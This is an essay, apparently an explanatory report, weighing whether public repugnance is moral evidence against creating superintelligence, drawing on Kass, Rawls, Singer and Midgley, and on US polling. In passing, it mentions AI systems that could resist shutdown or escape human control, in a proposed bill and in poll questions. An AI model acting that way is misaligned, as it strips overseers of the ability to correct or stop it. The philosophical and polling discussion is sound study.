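# Whether moral repugnance is evidence against creating superhuman artificial minds

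## What it means to treat a feeling as moral evidence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, have said they intend to build one. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters in a new study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Suppose many of those opponents, when asked why, could say only that the idea of a mind superior to ours repels them. Should their reaction change anyone's view of whether building a superintelligence would be wrong?

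In 1997, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that revulsion at human cloning expressed a wisdom that argument could not fully capture. An equally familiar view is that a feeling is only a fact about the person who has it, so a shudder at the idea of superintelligence is not an argument against it. Choosing between these views requires careful wording, because people who "recoil" may be having quite different reactions.

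Disgust is revulsion and a wish to avoid contact, first of all towards spoiled food, disease and bodily waste. Repugnance is revulsion at an act or prospect as wrong or degrading, with or without bodily disgust. A reader who learns from an old court record that a father handed over his daughter to settle a debt may feel it, though there is nothing on the page to smell or touch. Unease is the broadest term and covers any negative reaction to a prospect, including fear and distrust. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main worry about AI, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He is uneasy, but nothing he said suggests that he finds the trucks repugnant.

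LibreTexts' *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a textbook chapter, presents Kass's argument as a comparison in which moral revulsion protects people from abominable acts, just as revulsion at the smell of rotting food protects them from food poisoning. The comparison assumes that moral revulsion is a reliable guide, which is the point in dispute. People can check their revulsion at the smell because those who eat rotten food tend to fall ill, but there is no such simple check for moral revulsion.

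### Why moral philosophers rely on intuitions

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems true without any inference from an argument. Repugnance usually comes with one ("that's wrong"), so its value as evidence depends partly on the value of intuitions in general. Philosophers' practice supports Kass on this point, because they use intuitions constantly. Harman (2015), in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics*, gives two famous examples. Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people ought to give far more to famine relief starts from the claim that a man who passes a drowning child only he can save ought to rescue the child, even if he muddies his suit. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion also depends on a verdict about a particular case. In both papers, the reader is supposed to accept the verdict first and then accept the general conclusion because of it.

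The usual justification for working this way is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. The thinker begins with her judgements about right and wrong, at any level of generality, and looks for principles that would explain them and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgement clash, she revises one or the other until they agree.

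Someone who finds even a safe and friendly superintelligence repugnant, but believes that whatever harms nobody is permissible, has a clash of this sort. She can keep the principle and dismiss the reaction as a quirk, or keep the reaction and conclude that the principle was too simple. Rawls's method does not settle in advance which she should do. Even her firmest convictions are what he called "provisional fixed points". In the "wide" version he favoured, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what psychology and other sciences have found about people.

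Rawls did not let every reaction in at the start. He wanted considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, when they are "not scared or upset", and when they stand to gain or lose nothing by the answer. He also discarded judgements that people make with hesitation. These conditions bite rather hard here. Many people who dislike the idea of superintelligence know little about it, some are frightened, and a truck driver has a livelihood at stake. On Rawls's terms their reactions are candidates for the status of considered judgements, and some will not make it. (Other philosophers are more permissive. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions, as philosophical theories are, and that the job is to bring all of them into balance.)

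Rawls described one person working out her own view, whereas a poll collects the views of strangers. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, defends a limited role for public opinion as a source of judgements about cases, because philosophers' judgements are more likely than the public's to bend towards principles they already hold. A philosopher may still reject the public's judgements, but if she never adjusts her theory to them, we may doubt that she is using reflective equilibrium seriously. A poll might therefore reasonably move someone by alerting her to a judgement she had missed or talked herself out of. This is weak pressure, because the respondents have not gone through the mutual correction of judgements and principles that gives the method its point.

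Critics doubt that the method leads to truth at all. Richard Brandt objected that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief is no evidence of its credibility, so the method could produce beliefs that are coherent but false. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that professional philosophers' verdicts shifted with the order and framing of the cases, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium can correct for such distortions once the thinker knows about them. That seems right, though the correction is limited by how well the thinker understands the distortions.

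### Singer's objection

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, goes further and denies that common intuitions are data for a moral theory. A scientist has to respect her observations because she is trying to explain the world that produced them. Singer holds that a moral theory instead answers the question "What ought we to do?", and that explaining why people hold their moral views is a separate task, perhaps one for historians. So a theory could reject every common intuition and still be better than its rivals.

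He supports this with evidence about where intuitions come from. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, without harm to either. Most people quickly called it wrong. They gave reasons, dropped them when they remembered the details, and often ended with something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Most people would throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but most would refuse to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the same trolley. Greene found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people judged "personal" acts such as the push, and the minority who approved of such acts took longer to answer.

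Singer's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors lived in small groups where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, and they evolved a quick emotional aversion to it. They did not evolve a similar aversion to killing someone by flipping a railway switch. Singer sees no moral importance in the fact that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not.

If Singer is right, Kass's case is weaker. The response to Haidt's siblings is very close to what Kass had in mind, a conviction that outlasts every reason offered for it. Kass would take that persistence as a sign of depth, while on Singer's account it shows that the reasons never produced the conviction. The argument also applies awkwardly to superintelligence. None of our ancestors met an artificial mind more capable than a human one, so any gut reaction to the prospect presumably comes from a reaction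 to something older that it resembles.

But the argument has gaps, and Singer points out some of them himself. He describes Greene's results as preliminary. He accepts that no brain scan can prove a moral view right or wrong, and that dismissing an intuition because of its origin takes a further moral argument. That further step is the claim that killing up close is no worse than killing at a distance, which itself looks much like an intuition. Singer also keeps some intuitions. He suggests that we have a "rational intuition", not owed to evolution, that five deaths are worse than one, and he grants that separating the rational intuitions from the rest is a large and difficult task. His own drowning child example shows the difficulty, since a child in trouble nearby is just the kind of emergency our ancestors faced. He could answer that the verdict also follows from an impartial concern for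 everyone's good, which would make the intuition dispensable, but readers might not accept his conclusion about famine relief without the intuition. Hauskeller (2015), in *Peter Singer on Ethics and Intuitions*, sees the paper as part of a growing pattern among utilitarian-leaning ethicists, who present some scientific finding as showing that common moral convictions are unfounded.

Defenders of Rawls have a simpler reply, that if evolution has distorted some judgements, his method lets the thinker discount them. Singer answers that a method so accommodating is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon concedes much of this, but points out that the method still forbids exempting a class of judgements from scrutiny or rejecting one in advance. Both sides accept that learning where an intuition came from can make it less credible, and they disagree mainly about how much credibility it has before anyone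 examines its origin.

### Outweighed evidence and undermined evidence

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, use the word "defeat" for the loss of justification in the light of new information. Kelp's *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* separates two forms of it. In rebutting defeat, someone gains a reason to think her belief is false, as when a detective with fingerprints and DNA against a suspect discovers an ironclad alibi that outweighs them. In undercutting defeat, someone gains a reason to distrust the source of his belief, as when a person who sees a red surface learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The surface may well be red, but he can't tell by looking.

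Suppose you open a carton of milk, it smells sour, and you conclude that it has spoiled. If nine in ten spoiled cartons smell sour and one in twenty fresh cartons does too (these numbers are invented), then a sour smell is eighteen times as probable when the milk is spoiled as when it is fresh. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

Now you remember that you bought the milk this morning from a shop where perhaps one carton is bad for every five hundred good ones. The smell multiplies those odds by eighteen, to 18 to 500, which raises the probability that the milk is off from about 0.2% to about 3.5%. The smell still counts as evidence, but your other evidence outweighs it, and the milk is very probably fine. If the shop sold one bad carton for every ten good ones, the same smell would make it more likely than not that the milk was off.

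Suppose instead that you have just wiped out the fridge with vinegar. You would notice a sour smell whether or not the milk had turned, so the likelihood ratio is about one and the smell is almost no evidence either way. Discounting the smell doesn't make the milk more likely to be good than you thought before sniffing it. If you gave the ten-day-old carton a 50% chance of being bad then, the chance is still about 50%.

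People arguing about repugnance often miss that discrediting a reason against something gives no reason in favor of it. A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because what caused it is unconnected with its truth. A critic who showed that people recoil from superintelligence only because of film villains would have removed one reason for thinking it wrong to build, but would have given no reason to think it permissible. A promise of cures for major diseases might outweigh the repugnance, but the repugnance would still count as evidence against building it.

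Defeat also comes in degrees. McGrath, another epistemologist, counts a reduction in support as defeat, as well as a total loss. A faint whiff of vinegar, for example, would weaken the evidence of your nose without destroying it. Defeaters can also mislead. If a housemate invented the story about the vinegar, you were right to doubt the smell while you had reason to believe him, but once you find out, the smell counts as evidence again. The same applies to a debunking explanation of repugnance that rests on a study later discredited.

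### Danger and wrongness

People who oppose superintelligence may treat their repugnance as evidence for either of two claims. The first is that superintelligence is dangerous, meaning that it would probably escape control or do great harm in some other way. The second is that creating it would be wrong even if it were safe. Danger can make an act wrong, since it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives, but that wrongness disappears with the risk. By contrast, most people think it is wrong to secretly read a friend's diary, even if the reader is never found out and does no harm. Whether creating a superior mind could likewise be wrong without hurting anyone is a separate question from whether engineers can control it.

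Public debate tends to merge objections to the dangers of superhuman AI with objections to building it at all. In Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz found it strange that people say "we have to be really careful" about such systems when they could say that they don't need them. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, ban programs capable of surpassing human cognition and resisting attempts to shut them down. A supporter of that ban might object only to the programs' ability to resist shutdown. The public statement covered in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates the two objections better. Its signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence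 until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, and the second condition makes room for people who would object even to a perfectly safe system.

Poll answers are hard to sort for the same reason. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of US adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. The 34% are worried about danger. People who chose "never" may think that creating superhuman AI is wrong in itself, or they may believe that no one could ever make it safe.

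Arguments from repugnance are distinctive because they bear on the claim of wrongness. For danger there is better evidence than anyone's shudder: tests of AI systems, records of accidents, the analysis of people who study control. If creating a safe superintelligence would still be wrong, no safety test could reveal it, and moral judgement is about all there is to go on. So a judge who wants to know whether public unease is evidence of that wrongness has these questions to answer, in this order:

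1. What exactly does the argument from repugnance claim, and does it carry over from cloning to AI?
2. How many people feel uneasy about superintelligence, and how firmly?
3. Is their unease repugnance, or is it fear of harm?
4. Do gut reactions of this kind carry moral information at all?
5. Would prejudice produce the same reaction?
6. Would mere attachment to the way things are produce it?
7. How much weight is left, and what does that weight justify?

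## Stating the argument from repugnance, for cloning and for AI

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Polls found overwhelming opposition to cloning people, and President Clinton gave a national commission ninety days to report on its ethics. Kass (1997), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, called for a permanent ban. According to a 1998 version of his essay, the commission found human cloning morally unacceptable "at this time" and proposed prohibiting it for three to five years. Kass had already argued that a pause until the technique was safe would avoid the main question of whether cloning a person is wrong in itself. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence similarly disagree about whether creating it is wrong in itself.

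### Kass's argument, step by step

Kass was writing for a magazine and did not number his premises. His central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Father-daughter incest, cannibalism and the mutilation of corpses horrify people, and nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror.
2. The horror is not suspect merely because the argument is missing.
3. So in some "crucial cases" repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.
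4. People of all kinds find human cloning repugnant.
5. They find it repugnant because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, and not because it is strange or new.
6. So cloning belongs with incest and cannibalism, and widespread revulsion at it is evidence that it is wrong.
7. Anyone who wants to dismiss the revulsion as timidity or superstition must therefore make the case for doing so.

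Kass's best example is incest. He distrusts people who explain what is wrong with it only by the genetic risks of inbreeding. Most people are just as horrified by incest between a father and daughter who cannot conceive, even though the genetic argument doesn't apply to them. A better argument is that a father's authority makes his daughter's consent worth little. That covers most real cases, but few people would feel much easier if the daughter were forty-five and had lived abroad for twenty years.

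Kass also lists rape and murder, which complicates the first premise, because the harm to the victim is reason enough to condemn them. He must mean that no argument matches the force of the horror. That is true, but an argument for leaving a burning house doesn't match the force of the panic either, and nobody concludes that the panic contains knowledge the argument lacks.

The phrase "crucial cases" is a bigger problem. Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though he adds that this has not always been for the better. He therefore needs a way to tell the crucial cases from the rest, but he doesn't offer one. His examples don't give him one either, because his readers already condemned all of them. They show that repugnance often accompanies a sound moral judgement, but people still disagree about what the sound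 judgement is on cloning, and even more so on superintelligence.

He has better support for the breadth of the reaction. He found it among believers and atheists, intellectuals and ordinary people, and Dolly's creator had said he would find cloning a human being offensive. Agreement among people who share little else is harder to attribute to one religion or party.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, that people are reacting to more than novelty. Kass supports it by listing what repels them: mothers and daughters who are twins, a child made as an exact replacement for one who died, embryos kept frozen as a source of spare tissue, and the vanity of people who would copy themselves. These complaints are fairly specific. Dolly was just as novel, yet Kass was content for research on cloning animals to continue.

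A friend asked Kass whether he would have defended asexual reproduction as natural and full of meaning if humans had always reproduced that way and someone then invented sex. Kass replied that human life, or even higher animal life, would be impossible without sex, and that only the lowest organisms manage without it. That isn't quite right, since several species of whiptail lizard are all female and reproduce asexually. Kass also rejected the example without saying what he would have thought in that world.

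### The arguments that need no shudder

Kass thought the wisdom of repugnance "can be partially articulated", and he spent much of the essay on arguments that don't depend on the reader feeling revulsion. He argued that cloning a person would be an unethical experiment on the child, since Dolly's makers had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb. A cloned child would also be a parent's genetic twin, and people would keep comparing the two. Choosing a child's whole genetic blueprint would turn begetting into manufacture, and would wrongly place the parent above the child as a maker is above his product. Kass predicted that cloning parents would have expectations for their children, where most parents have hopes, and he called this despotism even when the parents meant it kindly.

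Judging by these arguments, he thinks repugnance protects goods such as a child's separate identity, clear ties of kinship, and parents' readiness to accept whatever child they have.

Repugnance doesn't simply add to the weight of the arguments against cloning. If the arguments are sound, cloning is wrong whether or not anyone recoils from it. And if people recoil because they dimly perceive the same facts that the arguments describe, their repugnance adds little evidence. It is evidence in its own right only if it responds to something the arguments leave out. Kass believes that it does, but by his own account nobody can fully state what that something is, which makes his claim hard to check.

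### Proof, evidence or prompt

Readers disagree about Kass partly because he makes claims of at least three different strengths, sometimes within a page of each other.

| Reading | What repugnance does | Where Kass seems to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | It settles that the act is wrong. | People perceive the violation "immediately and without argument"; souls that no longer shudder are "shallow". |
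| Evidence that can be overridden | It counts against the act until something outweighs or discredits it. | Widespread revulsion is "prima facie evidence"; some old repugnances have gone, and not always for the worse. |
| Prompt to inquire | It tells people to look for what is at stake, and the arguments they find then do the work. | Repugnance warns us; it protects goods that the usual approaches overlook; reason can state part of its wisdom. |

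The choice matters to a woman who has heard every argument against building a safe superintelligence, found them all weak, and still feels repugnance. If repugnance is proof, she knows that building it would be wrong. If repugnance is evidence, she has some reason to think so, though other reasons may outweigh it. If it is only a prompt to examine the arguments, she has already done that and need not consider the matter further.

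Kass is best read as treating repugnance as evidence. He cannot consistently treat it as proof, given what he concedes about past repugnances. Near the end of the essay, he says that a ban would oblige cloning's supporters to show what great social or medical good only cloning could bring. That requirement would be pointless if no good could outweigh the evidence from repugnance. He also allows that someone might undermine this evidence by exposing a repugnance as timidity or superstition.

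But calling repugnance evidence does not justify Kass in putting the burden of argument "entirely" on the other side. A smoke alarm that burnt toast sets off nine times in ten still justifies leaving the building, but only because staying in a real fire is so much worse than leaving for no reason. Kass needs a similar claim about the stakes to shift the whole burden, and he makes one. He argues that some changes to human nature are probably irreversible and that we should not count on repairing the damage afterwards. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it would apply equally to an irreversible change that repelled nobody.

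### Devlin, Hart and the law

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, gave public revulsion an official role before Kass did. In 1957 the Wolfenden committee, appointed by the British government, recommended decriminalizing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, on the ground that some private immorality is not the law's business. In *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), Devlin disagreed with that principle. He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together as much as its government does. In his view, a society may defend its morality by law just as it defends its government with laws against treason, and no theory can mark out in advance a private area that the law must never enter.

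Devlin identified a society's morality by asking what any twelve people in a jury box could be expected to agree on after discussion. He did not require them to reason their way to agreement, and he accepted that such people judge largely by feeling. A majority's dislike was not enough for him, and he thought it wrong for opponents of reform to be swayed simply by disgust. But he thought lawmakers could not ignore disgust that was "deeply felt and not manufactured", because it was a good sign that people had reached the limits of their tolerance. Even then, he wanted a calm, deliberate judgment that the practice injured society. He also wanted the law to move slowly on any new moral question, since the indignation might subside within a generation.

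Devlin's argument gives Kass only limited support, because Kass must also claim that the public is right. Devlin used disgust to measure what a society would tolerate, and that measurement can be accurate even if the society is mistaken. He said that monogamy binds non-Christians in England because their society has adopted it, "rightly or wrongly". A follower of Devlin might therefore support a ban on superintelligence because superintelligence disgusts the public, without believing that the disgust reveals anything wrong with it.

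H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replied to Devlin that general disgust may be well founded but may equally come from prejudice, superstition, ignorance or misunderstanding, and that lawmakers should find out which before they punish anyone. (Martha Nussbaum later made a similar objection to Kass.) In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart added that Devlin had produced no evidence that societies fall apart when private sexual morality changes. Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men over twenty-one in England and Wales in 1967, and English society did not disintegrate. But Dworkin (1999) sided with Devlin on the enforcement of morality in *Devlin was right*.

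Hart's demand that people show a repugnance to be sound before acting on it conflicts with Kass's seventh premise, which requires those who distrust the repugnance to discredit it. Hart's placement of the burden of proof seems right when acting on the repugnance would send people to prison for how they live. It is less obviously right when the repugnance is towards something a company proposes to do to everyone.

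### Jonas and Midgley on feelings as a starting point

Hans Jonas, a German-American philosopher whom Kass names among the early opponents of cloning, gave fear a more modest role than Kass gives repugnance. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed a "heuristics of fear". He argued that people often learn what they value only when they see it under threat, so anyone judging a powerful technology should imagine its remote effects and then try to feel the fear they deserve. He called this a useful first word in ethics, but not the last. Jonas wanted people to work at feeling this fear because a distant catastrophe frightens nobody by itself, whereas Kass trusts repugnance because it arises without effort. Jonas's method also applies more naturally to the dangers of superintelligence than to whether creating a safe one would be wrong, though imagining a future in which humans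 no longer decide anything important could teach people that they care about deciding.

The British philosopher Mary Midgley argues in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000) that the gut sense that a technology is repugnant sometimes has legitimate objections behind it, which people can spell out over time and then endorse or dismiss. She expects to find such objections because, as she explains in her book chapter *Biotechnology and the Yuk Factor*, she thinks feelings always contain thoughts, many of which the person has not yet put into words. Someone who felt no outrage at slavery, and took only a theoretical interest in whether it was wrong, would have missed the point of morality. But disgust can also come from chance associations, unfamiliarity or a purely physical aversion, such as some people's horror of cats. So we have to find out what thought a feeling contains and then judge that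 thought.

Midgley's best historical example is disgust at cruelty. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne and a few others expressed disgust at judicial torture and savage punishments, which most of their contemporaries took for granted. Other people listened because the feeling was so strong, and over time a reform movement worked out the reasons. The revulsion came before the accepted arguments and turned out to be right, which none of Kass's examples shows. But this is only one case, and Midgley chose it knowing the outcome.

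She also questions whether wrongness can be neatly separated from danger. Some acts, she argues, have bad consequences that follow from what is wrong with them, as slavery breeds bitterness and habitual lying destroys trust. Mad cow disease apparently arose because farmers saved money by giving cattle feed that contained the remains of sheep, and Britons thought that people who treated a grazing animal with such contempt had asked for trouble. A critic of superintelligence could likewise argue that people who build a mind superior to their own, and expect it to serve them for ever, are asking for trouble, and that their arrogance is wrong even if no harm follows. The argument is suggestive, but people make it most readily after harm has occurred.

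Midgley applied her method to genetic engineering and found an objection to treating species as infinitely malleable. Gonzalez-Arnal, in *Are chimeras 'natural'?*, replies that chimeras, organisms that combine material from different species, are not unnatural according to current evolutionary biology, and that the "yuk" they provoke should not count in a moral evaluation. Evidence can bear on this dispute. Anyone who follows Midgley has to state an objection that others could refute, whereas Kass's appeal to a wisdom beyond words protects him from refutation.

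### Caplan's reply

The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees with Kass, although he also relies on moral intuitions and holds that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. In a 2009 post on Econlib, he objected that Kass seems to think people judge best when emotion overcomes them. Caplan thinks they ought to calm down first. He still feels faint at the sight of a syringe, but he has an injection if he thinks he needs one.

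He seized on Kass's admission that people have come to accept some of yesterday's repugnances, and supplied a list of them: vaccination, dissection, religious toleration, interracial marriage, Caesarean sections, Indian food. From this he concluded that repugnance is "habitually unreliable", and he named four conditions in which people should discount it:

- the thing is unfamiliar;
- it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body;
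- other people are encouraging the reaction;
- people easily get used to the thing.

Caplan thinks that human cloning meets all four. He expects that people would accept clones as readily as they accepted in vitro fertilisation (which Kass had also opposed in its early days), and he doubts that Kass would tell a clone that she should never have existed. This last point doesn't answer Kass, because he objects to the act of cloning, and a person can condemn how a child was conceived without wishing that the child didn't exist.

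The list of errors proves less than Caplan claims. To show that repugnance is habitually unreliable, he would also have to count its successes, such as most people's revulsion at torture or at sex with children, and he doesn't. His fourth condition is also open to dispute, since people can get used to bad things. A commenter on the post gave the opposite example of industrial slaughterhouses, which tend to disgust people more once they learn how they operate. A better test may be whether repugnance fades as people learn more about something, rather than as they simply see more of it. Still, Caplan has shown that someone can take moral intuitions seriously and reject Kass, because a considered judgement about a case is different from a surge of revulsion, even when both support the same conclusion.

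### The American Enterprise Institute's council

In February 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning research institute in Washington, announced a nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics. Its organisers had in mind the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass had led. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document, Boyd cites Kass's phrase and calls ordinary citizens' gut reactions worthy starting points for ethical reflection, but adds that they "may provoke more than they prove". He consistently treats repugnance as a prompt for reflection.

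Boyd shows how it works with the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind seventy-year-old prisoner in Louisiana who was preparing for a parole hearing when officials told him that an algorithm's risk score had made him ineligible for one. Boyd expects readers to be uneasy and asks them why. They may think that Alexander deserved parole, that the system ignored everything he had done since his conviction, or that a human being should have made the decision. These objections call for different remedies, and only the last would remain if the algorithm became perfectly fair. Boyd also describes a blind student who says that delivery robots, ChatGPT and an app that describes her surroundings have given her independence. He somewhat regrets that she needs to depend less on other people's kindness, but grants that many readers would find it churlish to refuse her the help.

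The document is mainly about chatbots. Boyd mentions superintelligence in passing when he questions the hope that it will cure cancer. He returns to it near the end, where he observes that some leading builders of AI openly want a superior intelligence to supersede the human race, and suggests that they already think of a person as an inferior computer. He does not argue that the public's revulsion shows superintelligence to be wrong, although he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the public call to prohibit it, and so has no obvious reason to hold back. Other writers with similar concerns also make their case without appealing to revulsion. *Will AI Be Alive?*, published in The New Atlantis, treats a future general AI as, in a partial sense, an artificial form of life, and recommends on grounds of prudence that people act as its stewards rather than its masters or slaves.

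### A reconstruction for superintelligence

The following argument is a reconstruction. It borrows Kass's structure, treats repugnance as evidence that other considerations can override, and replaces his weakest steps.

1. When people of very different outlooks find an act repugnant, and still do after careful thought, this is some evidence that the act is wrong, even if it has no identifiable victim.
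2. Many people of very different outlooks find the creation of a superintelligence repugnant, and would still do so if they were sure that it would harm nobody.
3. They are responding to real features of the project. Its makers would design a mind to order, a few people would take an irreversible step on everyone's behalf, and human judgement would no longer settle how humans live.
4. People are right to value what these features threaten.
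5. Fear of harm, prejudice, attachment to the present state of things and the influence of films do not, even together, explain the whole reaction.
6. So the repugnance is evidence that creating even a safe superintelligence would be wrong, and anyone who means to build one needs a reason strong enough to outweigh it.

This version works without the examples of incest and cannibalism, and without an unspoken wisdom that readers must take on trust. Kass simply denied that novelty explains the reaction, whereas the fifth premise lets a critic test each rival explanation. But the argument now depends on two claims about the public, in the second and fifth premises, that could easily turn out to be false.

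The fourth premise is more plausible than it may look. Imagine a man of forty whose mother makes all his decisions, and makes them better than he would. He is healthier and richer as a result, but most of us would still think he had lost something important. A defender of superintelligence can answer that a safe system might only give advice and let us decide. But people can keep the right to decide without being able to use their own judgment. Boyd describes military targeting systems in which a person approves every strike, while news reports suggest that operators have far too little time to verify the information behind it. Someone advised by a mind far beyond his own might likewise be able to do little except agree.

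### Where the comparison with cloning holds and where it fails

Kass complained that cloning would bring someone into existence according to "what we intend and design". That describes AI at least as well as it describes cloning. A cloner copies existing genes and then has to wait years to see what the child makes of them, whereas a company that trains an AI system chooses much of its manner and many of its abilities. The charge of overreach also applies to AI, since Kass saw repugnance as a revolt against "the excesses of human willfulness", and few projects are more willful than making one's own superior. He also anticipated the loss of human judgement, in a scenario he called the tyranny of expertise. An infertile couple ask a doctor to clone one of them, and he persuades them to choose a healthier and more talented donor from his catalogue instead.

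Kass objected that the maker of a clone stands above the child as a superior, but the makers of a superintelligence would be inferior to it, at least in ability. If they still controlled it, and it had moral status (that is, if its interests counted for their own sake), Kass's charge of despotism might apply fully to them. If they lost control, the worry would be about despotism over humans. A cloned child would certainly have moral status, so Kass did not have to ask whether cloners could wrong the child.

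Much of Kass's essay has no counterpart for AI. He grounds the wrongness of cloning in sex, birth, kinship and the body, but a superintelligence has no parents, childhood or place in a family, and nobody would grow up as its twin. It also has no fluids or organs, so Caplan can't discount repugnance toward it as squeamishness about them. But without a body to react to, it is less clear that people are feeling repugnance rather than some other kind of unease.

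The most damaging difference is that superintelligence has no connection to old taboos such as those against incest and cannibalism. No ancient rule forbade cloning, but Kass could connect it to incest, because a woman who bears her own clone becomes the mother of her twin, and confused kinship of that sort is part of what people dread about incest. People have told cautionary tales about artificial beings for centuries, *Frankenstein* among them, but those tales do not amount to a rule against making such beings. The nearest thing to a prohibition may be the biblical ban on worshipping what human hands have made. The New Atlantis predicts that many people would worship an AI that seemed alive, but the ban applies to the worshippers, not the makers.

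Human cloning was also an unusually easy case for Kass, for two reasons. First, he could say that almost nobody found the proposed reasons for it compelling, so the repugnance had little to outweigh. The companies building advanced AI, by contrast, promise cures for diseases that kill millions. Second, he could draw a clear line, because a doctor either implants a cloned embryo or does not. An AI company could move from a system that nobody minds to one that repels half the public through a series of upgrades, none of which repelled anyone when it was released.

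## Measuring public unease about superhuman AI

The second premise of the reconstructed argument is that many people would find even a harmless superintelligence repugnant. Polls show that unease about advanced AI is common in the United States, but roughly half of the people who oppose superhuman AI would accept it once it was safe. Pollsters have hardly ever asked about repugnance itself, so polls provide almost no evidence about it.

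### What pollsters have asked about superintelligence

In September 2023, YouGov polled Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes AI regulation. Vox reported that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know, and one question was about the goal of "delaying" superintelligence. Some of the 63% may therefore have wanted only a delay, not a ban.

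In the same year, the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people regard artificial minds, asked about bans in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It found that 63% of US adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Fear of losing control doesn't explain the 69% very well, because a sentient machine could be weak and harmless. Many people may, however, imagine a sentient machine as one that rebels.

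The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a fuller survey in October 2025. Bryson Gillette, the communications firm that conducted it, described superhuman AI to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents also read that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

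Bryson Gillette asked a simpler question a year later. Mousicos reports that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. This doesn't show that opposition fell from 64%, because the earlier figure includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe.

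In the 2026 poll, 61% also believed that humans would keep little or no control over a superintelligence. If all the opponents were in this group, fear of losing control could explain all of the opposition. Alternatively, all of the 39% who did not expect to lose control might have been opponents. The share of voters who oppose superintelligence without expecting to lose control of it could therefore be anything from zero to 39%. Cross-tabulating the two answers would narrow this range, though even opponents who expect humans to stay in control might object because they fear for their jobs.

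Also in September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed. Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules. A voter who wants only the pause has to accept the ban too or reject both.

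| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes, 16% no, 21% don't know | PC Gamer |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | US adults | Ban AI smarter than humans? | 63% support | AIMS survey |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 16% go ahead, 16% "ambiguous" | Bryson Gillette |
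| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI? | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose | Mousicos |

### Waiting for safety, or never building it

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) correctly reports near the top that a combined 64% would wait for proof of safety or never build superhuman AI. Further down, it puts the number after the words about waiting for scientific agreement on safety but before "or should never be developed at all". A hurried reader could conclude that 64% would wait and that a further group would never build it.

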